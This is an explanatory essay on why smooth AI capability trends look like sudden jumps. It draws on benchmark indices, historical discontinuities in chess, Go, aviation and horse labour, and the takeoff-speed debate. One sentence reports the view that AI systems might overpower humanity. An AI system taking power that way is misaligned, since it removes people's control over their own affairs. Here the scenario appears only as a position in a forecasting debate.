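# Why steady AI progress looks sudden to the public and to governments

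## What it means for progress to be smooth and to look sudden

Most measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do have risen along fairly regular curves, but public and government awareness of AI has grown in bursts, with stretches of indifference or doubt in between. This matters because laws and safety measures take time to prepare, and people who think a change was sudden tend to start preparing late.

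The half-year from August 2025 to February 2026 is an example of smooth progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale, the Capabilities Index (ECI), and has fitted a straight line to the record scores since September 2024. When the developer OpenAI released its language model GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the line was at 150.1 and the model scored 150.0. On 5 February 2026, the line was at 157.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2, a shortfall of less than a month's progress at the trend rate. The three records in between were all within little more than two points of the line.

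People who followed AI through the press saw a sudden reversal instead. Within weeks of GPT-5's release, New Scientist reported a slowdown and the Financial Times asked whether AI had hit a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* set out to rebut these and other headlines. The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) ran on 12 August. By the following February, the mood had reversed. *Something big is happening in AI*, by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026), compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and most others saw no reason to listen. The essay drew more than 80 million views on X, according to Bloomberg Opinion (2026). Around the same time, investors were selling software shares because they feared language models would replace those companies' products. Pringle's *Trillion-dollar AI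 market wipeout* (2026) reported that the bank J.P. Morgan put the loss in market value at about $2 trillion.

Public discussion of AI went from talk of a stall to talk of upheaval in six months, but the trend line did not bend. A perceived jump is a sudden change in what people believe AI can do, whether or not its abilities changed suddenly. February 2026 looks like one, whatever its cause. Newspaper readers may still have had good reason to change their minds, because an index of test scores is a poor guide to which products will sell, and share prices move on guesses about future profits. Pringle quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who held that as late as October markets had priced in a world where almost every tech company would win. On his account, the sell-off corrected that mistake, and no new AI ability is needed to explain it.

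### What counts as smooth

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Once models answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, their scores have little room left to rise, which researchers call saturation. To get around this, Epoch AI's ECI combines 41 benchmarks, estimating their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them. A model gets a higher index score by doing well on the harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with the scale fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model from the developer Anthropic) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's round number is therefore a convention, but it is informative that a line through thirteen record-setting models passes within a tenth of a point of it.

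That line is an estimate of a capability trend, which is the best score over time on a measure of what AI systems can do. Only record scores count, so the dozens of weaker models that came out in the same period don't affect the trend.

A trend is smooth when its new points lie close to what its earlier points predicted. A model released after the line was drawn is a stricter test than the points used to fit it, since a fitted line will usually pass near those points. Epoch AI fitted its line to record scores up to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Extended to early September, the line predicts a score of about 165. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 166, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A one-point difference means little, since the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shifted by nearly a point between the two publications.

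Smooth trends still look uneven over short periods. From 9 June until at least 13 August 2026, no release beat Fable 5, while the fitted line rose by two and a half points. Anyone following only the records would have seen a flat summer and then a climb. Epoch AI allows for this by drawing a band around the line where it expects the next record to fall nine times out of ten. In August 2025 the band was about six points wide, or five months of progress, so a developer could be a couple of months early or late and still land within it.

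Smooth progress can still be fast, and its pace can change. The ECI record rose by about 6 points a year among older models and has risen by about 14 a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined that change by fitting eight candidate curves to early data and checking how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures, the best description was two separate lines with a one-off jump between them, the second two to three times as steep as the first. The fourth measure, built from a set of machine-learning puzzles, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a break could easily have gone undetected. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can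 check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training, so the speed-up may cover a narrower range of skills than the headline numbers suggest.

Some smooth trends are exponential. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. This length is the model's time horizon. At a 50% success rate, METR's estimates, which Obsolete collects, run from nine seconds for GPT-3 (2020) to five minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. METR put the long-run doubling time at roughly seven months, with faster doubling in 2024 and 2025. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows predictably, and in under six years it becomes about a thousand times larger.

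### Sizing a jump in years

A jump in progress can only be identified by comparison with a forecast. AI Impacts, a research project on how AI might develop, used the past trend as that forecast when it searched the history of technology for sudden leaps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as a new point far above the earlier trend, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate.

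Suppose a score has been rising by 2 points a year and the trend predicts 60 for this year. A new system scores 70. That is 10 points above the forecast, and at the old rate 10 points would have taken five years, so the jump equals five years. In general:

size in years = (new score − forecast score) ÷ old rate per year

The forecast has to include the progress expected since the last record. In an example from AI Impacts, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, the trend was 2 units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The trend predicted 610, so the new development exceeds the forecast by 190 units, a discontinuity of 95 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible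 continuation of it.

Calculating how far a development is ahead of a trend is easy, but choosing which trend to project takes judgement. The SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it some 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and projecting that growth instead puts the ship 11 to 13 years ahead.

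The choice of measure can mislead even more. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of one brand of scooter, whose count went from zero to one on the first day of production. Because there had been no earlier progress, the formula gives infinitely many years' worth of progress in one day. AI Impacts sets such cases aside. A count of all scooters would have shown nothing remarkable.

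The same calculation can be applied to the ECI. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 142.7 in December 2024, when the trend line for the older kind of model stood at 134.3. That gap equals roughly sixteen months of progress at the old rate. It is plainly visible on a chart but far below the ten-year minimum AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity. At today's 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a model to score 140 points above the line, seven times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. When jumps are measured in years of progress, a faster-moving field needs a larger jump to reach the same threshold, so the absence of a discontinuity is no evidence that little has changed.

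### Five sources of an apparent jump

Smooth progress may look sudden because the measure is all-or-nothing. If a system must get ten digits right to earn any credit, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 70% to 95%, its score goes from about 3% to 60%.

Another is a threshold in use, a level of ability at which a system becomes useful, dangerous or better than its rival, so that a small gain has a large effect. Grace recounts that aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually from 1903, but none could compete with ocean liners until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. The first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record liner.

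Release lag, the time between a developer having a model and the public being able to use it, can also make progress look sudden. When the lag is long, the public can see several steps of progress at once. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, when the technology behind it was nearly a year old, according to Obsolete.

Attention can also surge without any change in the AI systems. Shumer's essay, for example, reached 80 million views less than two weeks after publication.

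Sometimes the ability itself improves suddenly. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, again on Grace's figures.

Several of these can apply at once. The 1919 flight fits two of the five descriptions, because the speed record for crossing the Atlantic was also an all-or-nothing measure that left out any fast aeroplane that could fly only half the distance. Nuclear weapons were a real jump that also involved a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Shumer's essay came within a week of two major releases, GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both were released on 5 February 2026, and both were slightly below the ECI line.

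Different evidence identifies each of the five possible sources of a jump. If the jump comes from the way ability is measured, giving partial credit for the same answers should show gradual improvement instead. If progress crossed a threshold, some other quantity should have been rising steadily beforehand, as the range of aeroplanes was. A release lag shows up in the developer's own dates for completing and releasing a model. If news coverage or share prices moved but no measure of ability did, the source is more likely to be attention, though the measures may have missed what people were reacting to. There is good reason to think a jump is real if it appears on several measures, however they are scored, and remains when each model is dated by its completion. The sections that follow apply these tests to cases from chess programs to the AI models of 2026.

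### Who notices, and when

Awareness lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when a given group recognizes it. The lag differs among specialists, the public and policymakers because they learn about AI in different ways.

Specialists watch the benchmarks and try the models, and people who work for a developer see a system before its release. Everyone else has to wait at least until the release to learn what the system can do, unless the developer gives early access or publishes results in advance. Even after release, these groups can differ on how important an event is. Obsolete suggests that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was perhaps a bigger event for insiders than ChatGPT had been a few months earlier, because it was the first of the two that seemed useful for much.

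The public mostly meets AI through products and news. Obsolete places the largest recent gains in programming and mathematics, but a person who asks a chatbot for recipes is unlikely to notice that it has become much better at proving theorems. AI can therefore improve a good deal before people see any change in the products they use or the news they read.

Policymakers may learn about a capability before the public does, because a developer or an agency can brief a minister about a model that voters have never heard of. But officials also read the same newspapers as everyone else. Once a legislature has recognised a capability, it still has to agree on what to do about it, and the awareness lag does not include that time.

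The same delay leaves people further behind when AI is improving faster. A legislator who in August 2026 still pictured AI as it had been a year before was about 14 points behind the ECI trend. At the slower rate of the older models, a year's delay would have left the legislator 6 points behind.

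## Chess and Go: steady ratings and sudden defeats

Computer chess has one of the longest performance records of any AI problem. A program that could play a complete game at a beginner's level appeared in 1957, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs then took about 49 years to overtake the best human player. The best-known event of that period was IBM's Deep Blue beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997. Steady improvement can easily end in a surprise like this, because a player's results do not change as steadily as the player's strength.

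### How rating differences become results

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings. A beginner has about 800 points and an average player about 1500, and the human record, which Magnus Carlsen set in May 2014, is 2882. Only the difference between two ratings matters for predicting a game. For a player who is d points ahead of an opponent, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 50%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%. Another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again, but the score was already so high that it only rises to 99%.

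The table follows a human whose rating stays fixed and who starts 400 points ahead of a program that gains 50 points a year.

| Year | Human's lead (Elo points) | Human's expected score | Change over two years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 91% | – |
| 2 | 300 | 85% | −6 |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | −9 |
| 6 | 100 | 64% | −12 |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | −14 |
| 10 | −100 | 36% | −14 |
| 12 | −200 | 24% | −12 |
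| 14 | −300 | 15% | −9 |
| 16 | −400 | 9% | −6 |

The program improves by the same amount every year, but the human's score falls more than twice as fast in the middle of the table as at either end. Eight years before the table starts, when the human is 800 rating points ahead, a year of the program's progress lowers the human's score by a third of a percentage point. In the first year after parity, the same progress lowers it by seven percentage points.

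The short note *step changes from steady progress* describes how this effect can mislead the leader, who sees years of nearly unchanged results and concludes that the margin is wide. The chess master David Levy recalled being in roughly this position. Programs had been getting stronger for twenty years by 1977, but Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, quote him as seeing no point in a formal challenge match against any program until that year, when one called Chess 4.5 began to do well.

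Rearranging the same formula converts a score back into a rating lead: d = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)). A human who scores 90% is 382 points ahead, and that lead lasts between seven and eight years against a program that gains 50 points a year. Someone who kept ratings could therefore have predicted parity while humans were still winning nearly every game. The estimate needs many games, because a player who scores 99% drops the equivalent of only one game in a hundred.

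### Ten years or fifteen

In his talk *Horses* (2025), Andy Jones, an early Anthropic researcher, compares chess programs to the engines that replaced horses. He argues that the programs improved steadily but became equal to humans suddenly. By his account, they gained 50 Elo points a year for forty years, and a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later.

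At Jones's rate of 50 points a year, ten years is too short for a human to go from winning 90% of games to winning 10%. The total gain of 500 points takes a human from 250 points ahead to 250 behind, or from an expected score of about 81% to 19%. Going from 90% to 10% takes 763 points, which is about fifteen years at Jones's rate. Doing it in ten would need 76 points a year. Draws can only lengthen the time, because someone who wins 90% of games scores at least 90%. At the slower average of 37.6 points a year that Thompson and colleagues calculate for 1957 to 2019, the change takes twenty years.

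Jones's dates also require an exceptional grandmaster. AI Impacts puts the crossover at 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. If programs gained 50 points a year, the best one would have been rated about 2600 in 2000. Kasparov at his peak would have scored 81% against it, but a grandmaster rated 2500, the minimum for the title, would have scored only 36%.

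For a player of Kasparov's strength, the actual ratings come closer to Jones's ten years than Jones's own steady rate does. By September 2008 the leading program was rated 3238, and a player rated 2851 would be expected to score 10% against it. But the program reached that rating through the one large irregularity in the modern record, so the case that best fits Jones's dates is a poor example of steady progress. The comparison is also approximate, because only a limited number of games between humans and computers connect their ratings.

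None of this affects Jones's main point that a constant rate of improvement produces little visible change for a long time and then a lot around parity. But the correction does lengthen the chess transition to fifteen years. Jones places chess between horses, which were replaced over decades, and his own work answering colleagues' questions, most of which an AI model took over in six months. Fifteen years is much closer to the timescale for horses, and would have given a professional player a good part of a career to notice the change.

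### Deep Blue and the Swedish list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association tests programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware, over thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* took the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and looked for departures from a straight line. It found no jump worth ten or more years of progress. The largest, in 2008, was worth four years.

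Part of that jump came from better hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the association moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and that the average program gained 120 points. That is more than two years of progress at 50 points a year. A new version of Rybka took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists also jumped with no change in hardware, so the software had improved too.

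Deep Blue does not appear on the Swedish list because it ran on a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess processors, so the list's smooth trend cannot show that Deep Blue was on trend. Counting back from 2006 at 50 points a year puts the best program on the list at roughly 2450 in 1997. If Deep Blue was as strong as Kasparov at his peak, it was about 400 points above that, or eight years ahead of programs on ordinary computers.

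Most of that lead probably came from hardware. Thompson and colleagues find that tenfold more computing power goes with 242 more Elo points in chess, and that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in strength. Deep Blue's designers had used a similar figure, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, when they planned the machine. On these figures, a 400-point lead takes between 45 and 100 times the computing power. IBM used extra hardware to reach this strength several years early, and its engineers could estimate in advance how much they would need. Grace also reprints a longer set of ratings, compiled by Luke Muehlhauser from several sources in 2011, that does include Deep Blue and its predecessors. She judged chess progress smooth on the scale of years from the 1960s until about 2008.

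The match was also weak evidence about strength. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, which AI Impacts notes does not show that it had a higher rating than Kasparov. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of scoring at least 3½ in a six-game match. The score was tied before the last game. If Kasparov had won it, estimates of Deep Blue's strength would have changed a little, but the headlines would have been about a human victory.

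People paid attention to the match result. AI Impacts describes the press coverage as substantial. According to a history of computer chess it quotes, a studio with about 500 seats sold out for all six games. Many people had long treated chess as a test of general intelligence. Kasparov said that he sometimes saw deep intelligence and creativity in the computer's moves, and he suggested that human players had intervened. The full studio shows that people were watching the match, but it is weak evidence of what the wider public believed about AI. The 2008 jump came after programs had passed the best humans, and no champion lost a title because of it.

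Deep Blue fits two of the previous section's explanations for an apparent jump, a threshold and a surge of attention. Part of the jump was also real, because Deep Blue was ahead of the programs people could run at home, though by less than ten years.

### How far AlphaGo beat the trend

Go is harder for computers than chess. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. A weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap, and each stone corresponds roughly to one grade of amateur strength.

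In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. Programs were weak enough at the time to make this plausible. Late that year, three trainee professionals in Taiwan each gave the leading program, Handtalk, an eleven-stone handicap, and one of them still won. Grace estimates that programs nevertheless improved by about one stone a year over three decades. Progress was less steady than in chess. In one annual challenge, the handicap that programs needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a year, and in another period it did not change for three years.

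In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. The public learned of the result only when DeepMind announced it the following January. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. In October 2017 DeepMind presented a version that had learned only by playing against itself and that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

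An 89% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 360 points under the Elo formula. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses the result to estimate when Go programs became superhuman. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half.

Forecasts are one of two kinds of support for the claim that AlphaGo came about a decade early. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best earlier programs, guessed that a computer would need perhaps ten more years to beat a top player without a handicap. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also estimated about a decade, by extrapolating a gain of one grade a year. AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016.

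The other kind is a calculation from ratings, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made in 2021. By DeepMind's figures, the self-taught program of 2017 was about 3,200 Elo points above the best system of 2012. Christiano took the earlier rate of progress to be 200 points a year, so the gain equalled sixteen years of progress in five, which put the program eleven years ahead of the earlier trend. He attributed at least two of those eleven years to more hardware during play and noted that games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences. He first estimated five or six years and ended at "probably 10".

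Ten years is the minimum for what AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity, so this case is right at the threshold. The result also depends on which version of AlphaGo is measured. Christiano estimated that the October 2015 version was only four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, with one of those stones due to hardware, which is not far from one stone a year. By his estimate, most of the break with the trend came over the next two years, after the result that caused the first shock.

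### Hardware, data and effort

In early 2016, before the match with Lee, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that people were comparing AlphaGo with the wrong trend. Earlier programs had come from individuals, pairs of programmers and small university groups. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project and trained the program on a large collection of human games.

AlphaGo also used far more hardware. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which charts the results of public games between programs and people, lists differences in hardware among the weaknesses of its data: an event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo played Fan Hui on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. In DeepMind's own tests, changing only the hardware moved AlphaGo from about 2200 Elo points to well over 3000, from amateur to professional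 strength.

In Thompson and colleagues' Go data, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 246 rating points, and programs gained an average of 84 points a year. (Their scale differs from DeepMind's, so these points do not convert directly into Christiano's.) By these figures, a program with a hundred times the computing power of its rivals should be almost six years ahead of them. This estimate probably overstates the effect of hardware, since powerful computers also tend to run newer and better software. Computing power accounts for only 49% of the variation in Go performance, far less than in chess. In experiments that Grace collected, researchers gave the same Go program more and more computing power, and each doubling improved its play less than the one before.

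Brundage also pointed out that other programmers had started using neural networks, the kind of learning system AlphaGo relied on, in 2014. A program by two Facebook researchers had gained two or three grades within months, but too late to appear in DeepMind's comparison. Some forecasts had also been good. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend of that time and predicted superhuman play in four years.

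Brundage concluded that AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the simple trend, and that nobody had modelled the trend well enough to say whether it was ahead after accounting for hardware, data and effort. That was a fair reading of the 2015 program, but it holds up less well for the October 2017 version, which used no human games and was much stronger. Brundage had said that success through self-play alone would be more impressive.

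An adjustment made afterwards also has limits. Someone who had only the ratings in 2013 would have been surprised, and to predict better would have needed to know how much Google was about to spend. By late 2015, however, the public knew that Google and Facebook were both working on Go. Forecasters adjusted quickly once the Fan Hui result was out. Shortly before the match with Lee, two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning.

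### What Yudkowsky and Christiano made of it

AlphaGo became a standard example in a dispute over whether AI progress will be continuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual AI revolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who did not. Paul Christiano later argued for continuity. He expects AI to transform the economy visibly before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. As a test of this view, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky thinks the economy could grow at an ordinary pace almost until AI systems overpower humanity.

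Yudkowsky took the Fan Hui result in January 2016 as proof that new algorithms can break a smooth trend, even without AI systems that improve themselves. In 2021 he argued that AlphaGo contained few ideas new to AI research and that a chart of its components would have shown gradual development, yet its playing strength jumped. He concluded that a system with 95% of the necessary technology need not have 95% of the ability, or even 10% of the effect on the world. He also admitted that AlphaGo had surprised him and that he had lost money betting against it.

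Christiano answered that Go had been a neglected problem. When few people work on a problem, a well-funded team can find large improvements that nobody has looked for. Valuable technologies attract many competitors, who look for improvements early and each take a smaller step. He expects AI to advance in these smaller steps, as aeroplanes, computers and solar panels did, and he regards nuclear weapons as the outer limit of how sudden its progress could plausibly be.

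Yudkowsky suspected that stones were chosen in hindsight as the measure of Go strength, to make the jump look small. Christiano had the stronger argument on this point, because the estimate of one stone a year dates from 2013, before AlphaGo existed.

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* frames the disagreement as whether improvement comes from existing systems moving up their own curves or from new systems arriving on steeper ones. AlphaGo was a new system on a steeper curve, and chess helps test how general that pattern is. Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he would expect a graph of chess strength to look like. Without claiming a strong opinion, Yudkowsky guessed at a slight rise in the slope around Deep Blue, then a levelling off, and another jump when DeepMind turned to chess. The Swedish list has no large jump at either point. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, which used methods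 like AlphaGo's, reached a little under 3500 points in 2017, according to its creators, and the best program on the Swedish list was rated 3529 in 2019.

That favours Christiano's explanation. Similar methods produced a leap in Go, where little work had been done before, and an ordinary-looking result in chess, where programmers had competed for decades. This is only one comparison, though, and Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind was aiming more for a simple, general program than for the strongest possible chess.

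AlphaGo shows that progress can jump about ten years ahead of a long and fairly regular trend, and that modest new ideas with a large budget are enough to cause the jump. A smooth past therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth future. But this case doesn't establish that such jumps are common, or that they happen where many rich competitors are already at work, as Yudkowsky's larger argument requires. Christiano's account explains why progress jumped in Go and not in chess, but it is hard to apply in advance because it depends on how one defines a field. In 2015, AI research as a whole was already attracting large companies, while computer Go was a small part of it where two people could still make a difference.

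## Horses, ocean liners, the internet and solar power

AI Impacts looked for jumps well beyond games, in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology, including the height of buildings and the energy of particle accelerators. The researchers collected inventions that someone suspected of causing a leap, partly by offering a bounty for suggestions, and then looked for a measure with a usable history that each invention might have moved. Jumps should therefore be more common in this collection than in technology generally, and AI Impacts treats its counts as a loose upper bound.

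Ten events put some measure more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. Besides the nuclear weapons, the giant steamship and the 1919 flight already described, the ten include an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another 53 events produced jumps that were smaller or that departed from trends too irregular to forecast with confidence. On average, the large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of the total progress in a trend. The share is probably lower for ordinary technologies because of how the researchers chose their cases.

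Jumps were most common in features that are desirable but not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this type averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting unclear ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. One plausible reason is that a builder with enough money can make something very large without being much better at building.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the growth rate. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The ECI followed a similar pattern when reasoning models arrived, jumping and then rising faster than before, although the jump equaled only sixteen months of progress.

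The study's two AI trends were the Swedish chess list and the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. Neither contained a jump of ten years or more. A neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet in 2012 with a result a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend rested on only two years of earlier results. The study left out Go, where the case for a ten-year jump is much stronger. Two trends are weak evidence about AI in general, and the choice of these two probably makes its past look smoother than it was.

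### Revolutions that are hard to find in the data

Penicillin is a standard example of a medical revolution, and AI Impacts looked for its effect on syphilis, one of its main early uses. American syphilis deaths fell steeply, but the fastest fall began slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using penicillin widely. Neither cases nor deaths show a sudden drop equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Penicillin does not seem to have been much more effective than the previous drug when patients completed the treatment, but it was far less unpleasant, so more of them probably completed it. Penicillin may have caused a jump in the treatment of other infections, since this evidence covers only syphilis.

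Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, brought an estimated 10 to 25 years' worth of progress at once in the amount one person could clean in a day. The data are poor, however, and two obscure gins from earlier in the century appear to have made much larger leaps. American cotton production was already growing very fast before Whitney's gin and continued on the same path afterward. People kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

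Some large jumps changed very little. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile. The gun carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a weapon may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. She found that a technology's fame was at best loosely related to whether it marked a sudden jump in progress, which is a reason for caution about inferring a leap in ability from the size of a reaction.

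### Crossing the Atlantic in one hop

The first non-stop transatlantic flight was famous, and it was also a clear jump in speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* gives its speed as 106 knots, or about 122 miles per hour, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump was so large because ships had been gaining only about a fifth of a knot a year. Those small gains still transformed the journey over a lifetime. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times* puts a typical crossing at eight or nine days in the 1860s, while the liner Mauretania took four and a half in 1907.

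Aeroplanes improved much faster, and their records show no leap to match the one over the Atlantic.

| Year | Speed record (mph) | Longest flight (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 38 | 24 |
| 1909 | 48 | 146 |
| 1910 | 68 | 363 |
| 1911 | 88 | 460 |
| 1912 | 108 | 628 |
| 1913 | 127 | 635 |
| 1914 | 135 | 1,181 |
| 1919 | 191 | 1,884 |

Aeroplanes were faster than ocean liners by 1905 at the latest, since even the fastest liner of 1909 averaged only about 30 miles per hour. But their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could stay in the air for the whole crossing. John Alcock and Arthur Brown did this in a converted bomber in June 1919, adding fourteen years of gains in speed to the record in one day. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first machine had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

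An observer in the summer of 1914 could have predicted that aircraft would soon cross the Atlantic. The distance record had doubled about every eighteen months since the end of 1909. At that pace it would have reached the width of the ocean during 1915, and the speed records showed that an aircraft making the crossing would be several times as fast as a ship. The estimate is rough, because different aircraft usually set the two records, and a crossing also required navigation over open water. The Daily Mail had already offered a £10,000 prize for the crossing in April 1913, when the longest flight was a third of the distance Alcock and Brown later covered. The war then suspended the contest for more than four years.

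Grace argues that people could have foreseen a later jump in the speed record, which came with the first intercontinental missile in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross an ocean, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Anyone who saw that rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the record would leap once rockets had the range.

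The flight was less of a turning point for passengers. The next record in AI Impacts' series dates from 1938, and airlines only began regular passenger flights across the Atlantic by aeroplane in 1939. An aeroplane that could barely make the crossing was enough to set a record, but a passenger business took another twenty years.

Forecasts like this are rarely possible for AI. Everyone knew how wide the Atlantic was, and aircraft range and speed were recorded separately. No one can say in advance which ECI score will let a model run a company's accounts unsupervised, or whether the obstacle is poor reliability, limited memory or something no benchmark measures.

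### What happened to the horses

Jones opened his talk with the replacement of horses by engines, before he described how computers overtook human chess players. By his account, engines improved steadily for two centuries, and then 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

The number of horses and mules on US farms fell from 18.9 million in 1930 to 7.6 million in 1950, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules*. That is a drop of 60%, so the farm census does not support the claim that 90% disappeared between those years. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak at 26.7 million in 1918, and a 90% fall from that peak took about forty years.

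| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 47% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 3.0 | 72% | 97% |

Farms lost about 490,000 to 630,000 horses and mules a year, on average, in each interval of the table, so the decline is close to a straight line on a chart. It looks like a collapse only in percentages, because the annual loss stayed similar while the stock shrank. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports falls of 44% over the two decades to 1940, 46% over the next ten years and 57% over the eight after that. Losses in single years between 1940 and 1958 varied more, from 979,000 animals in 1947 to 226,000 in 1958.

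Jones's figure fits city horses much better, though their decline came two decades earlier. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million horses off the farm in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The number fell by 89% in fifteen years, with most of the fall in the last five.

For most of the two centuries in which engines improved, they did not reduce the overall demand for horses. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how a railway cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine to one in about three years. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because railways created more work for horses carrying goods and passengers to and from the stations.

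In 1900, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, farmers had only steam engines and draft animals to supplement their own strength. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough a field but not weed between rows of growing plants. Manufacturers removed such limits one at a time, introducing a general-purpose tractor in 1924 and rubber tyres in 1932. The machine that finally displaced the farm horse was therefore still quite new in 1930, and anyone following the long trend in engines would have had trouble telling when they would replace horses on farms.

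The change was also hard to see in prices. As tractors spread, demand for horses fell, and a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915, after inflation. Cheaper horses and hay kept horses competitive with tractors, so study after study found little difference in cost. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the market was still adjusting at the time of these studies, and that researchers mistook this for a lasting balance.

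Horse breeders cut back long before most farms had a tractor. Raising a colt pays off only if someone wants a grown horse several years later. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing one. When that ratio fell, so did breeding. By the mid-1920s, six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed stallions and jacks as a decade earlier, and horses made up only 15 to 30% of the new pulling power farmers were acquiring. Tractors supplied half of all farm pulling power by about 1934, but it took until about 1951 for half of farms to own one. The date of the shift from horses to tractors therefore varies by about 25 years, depending on whether it is measured by breeding, pulling power or ownership.

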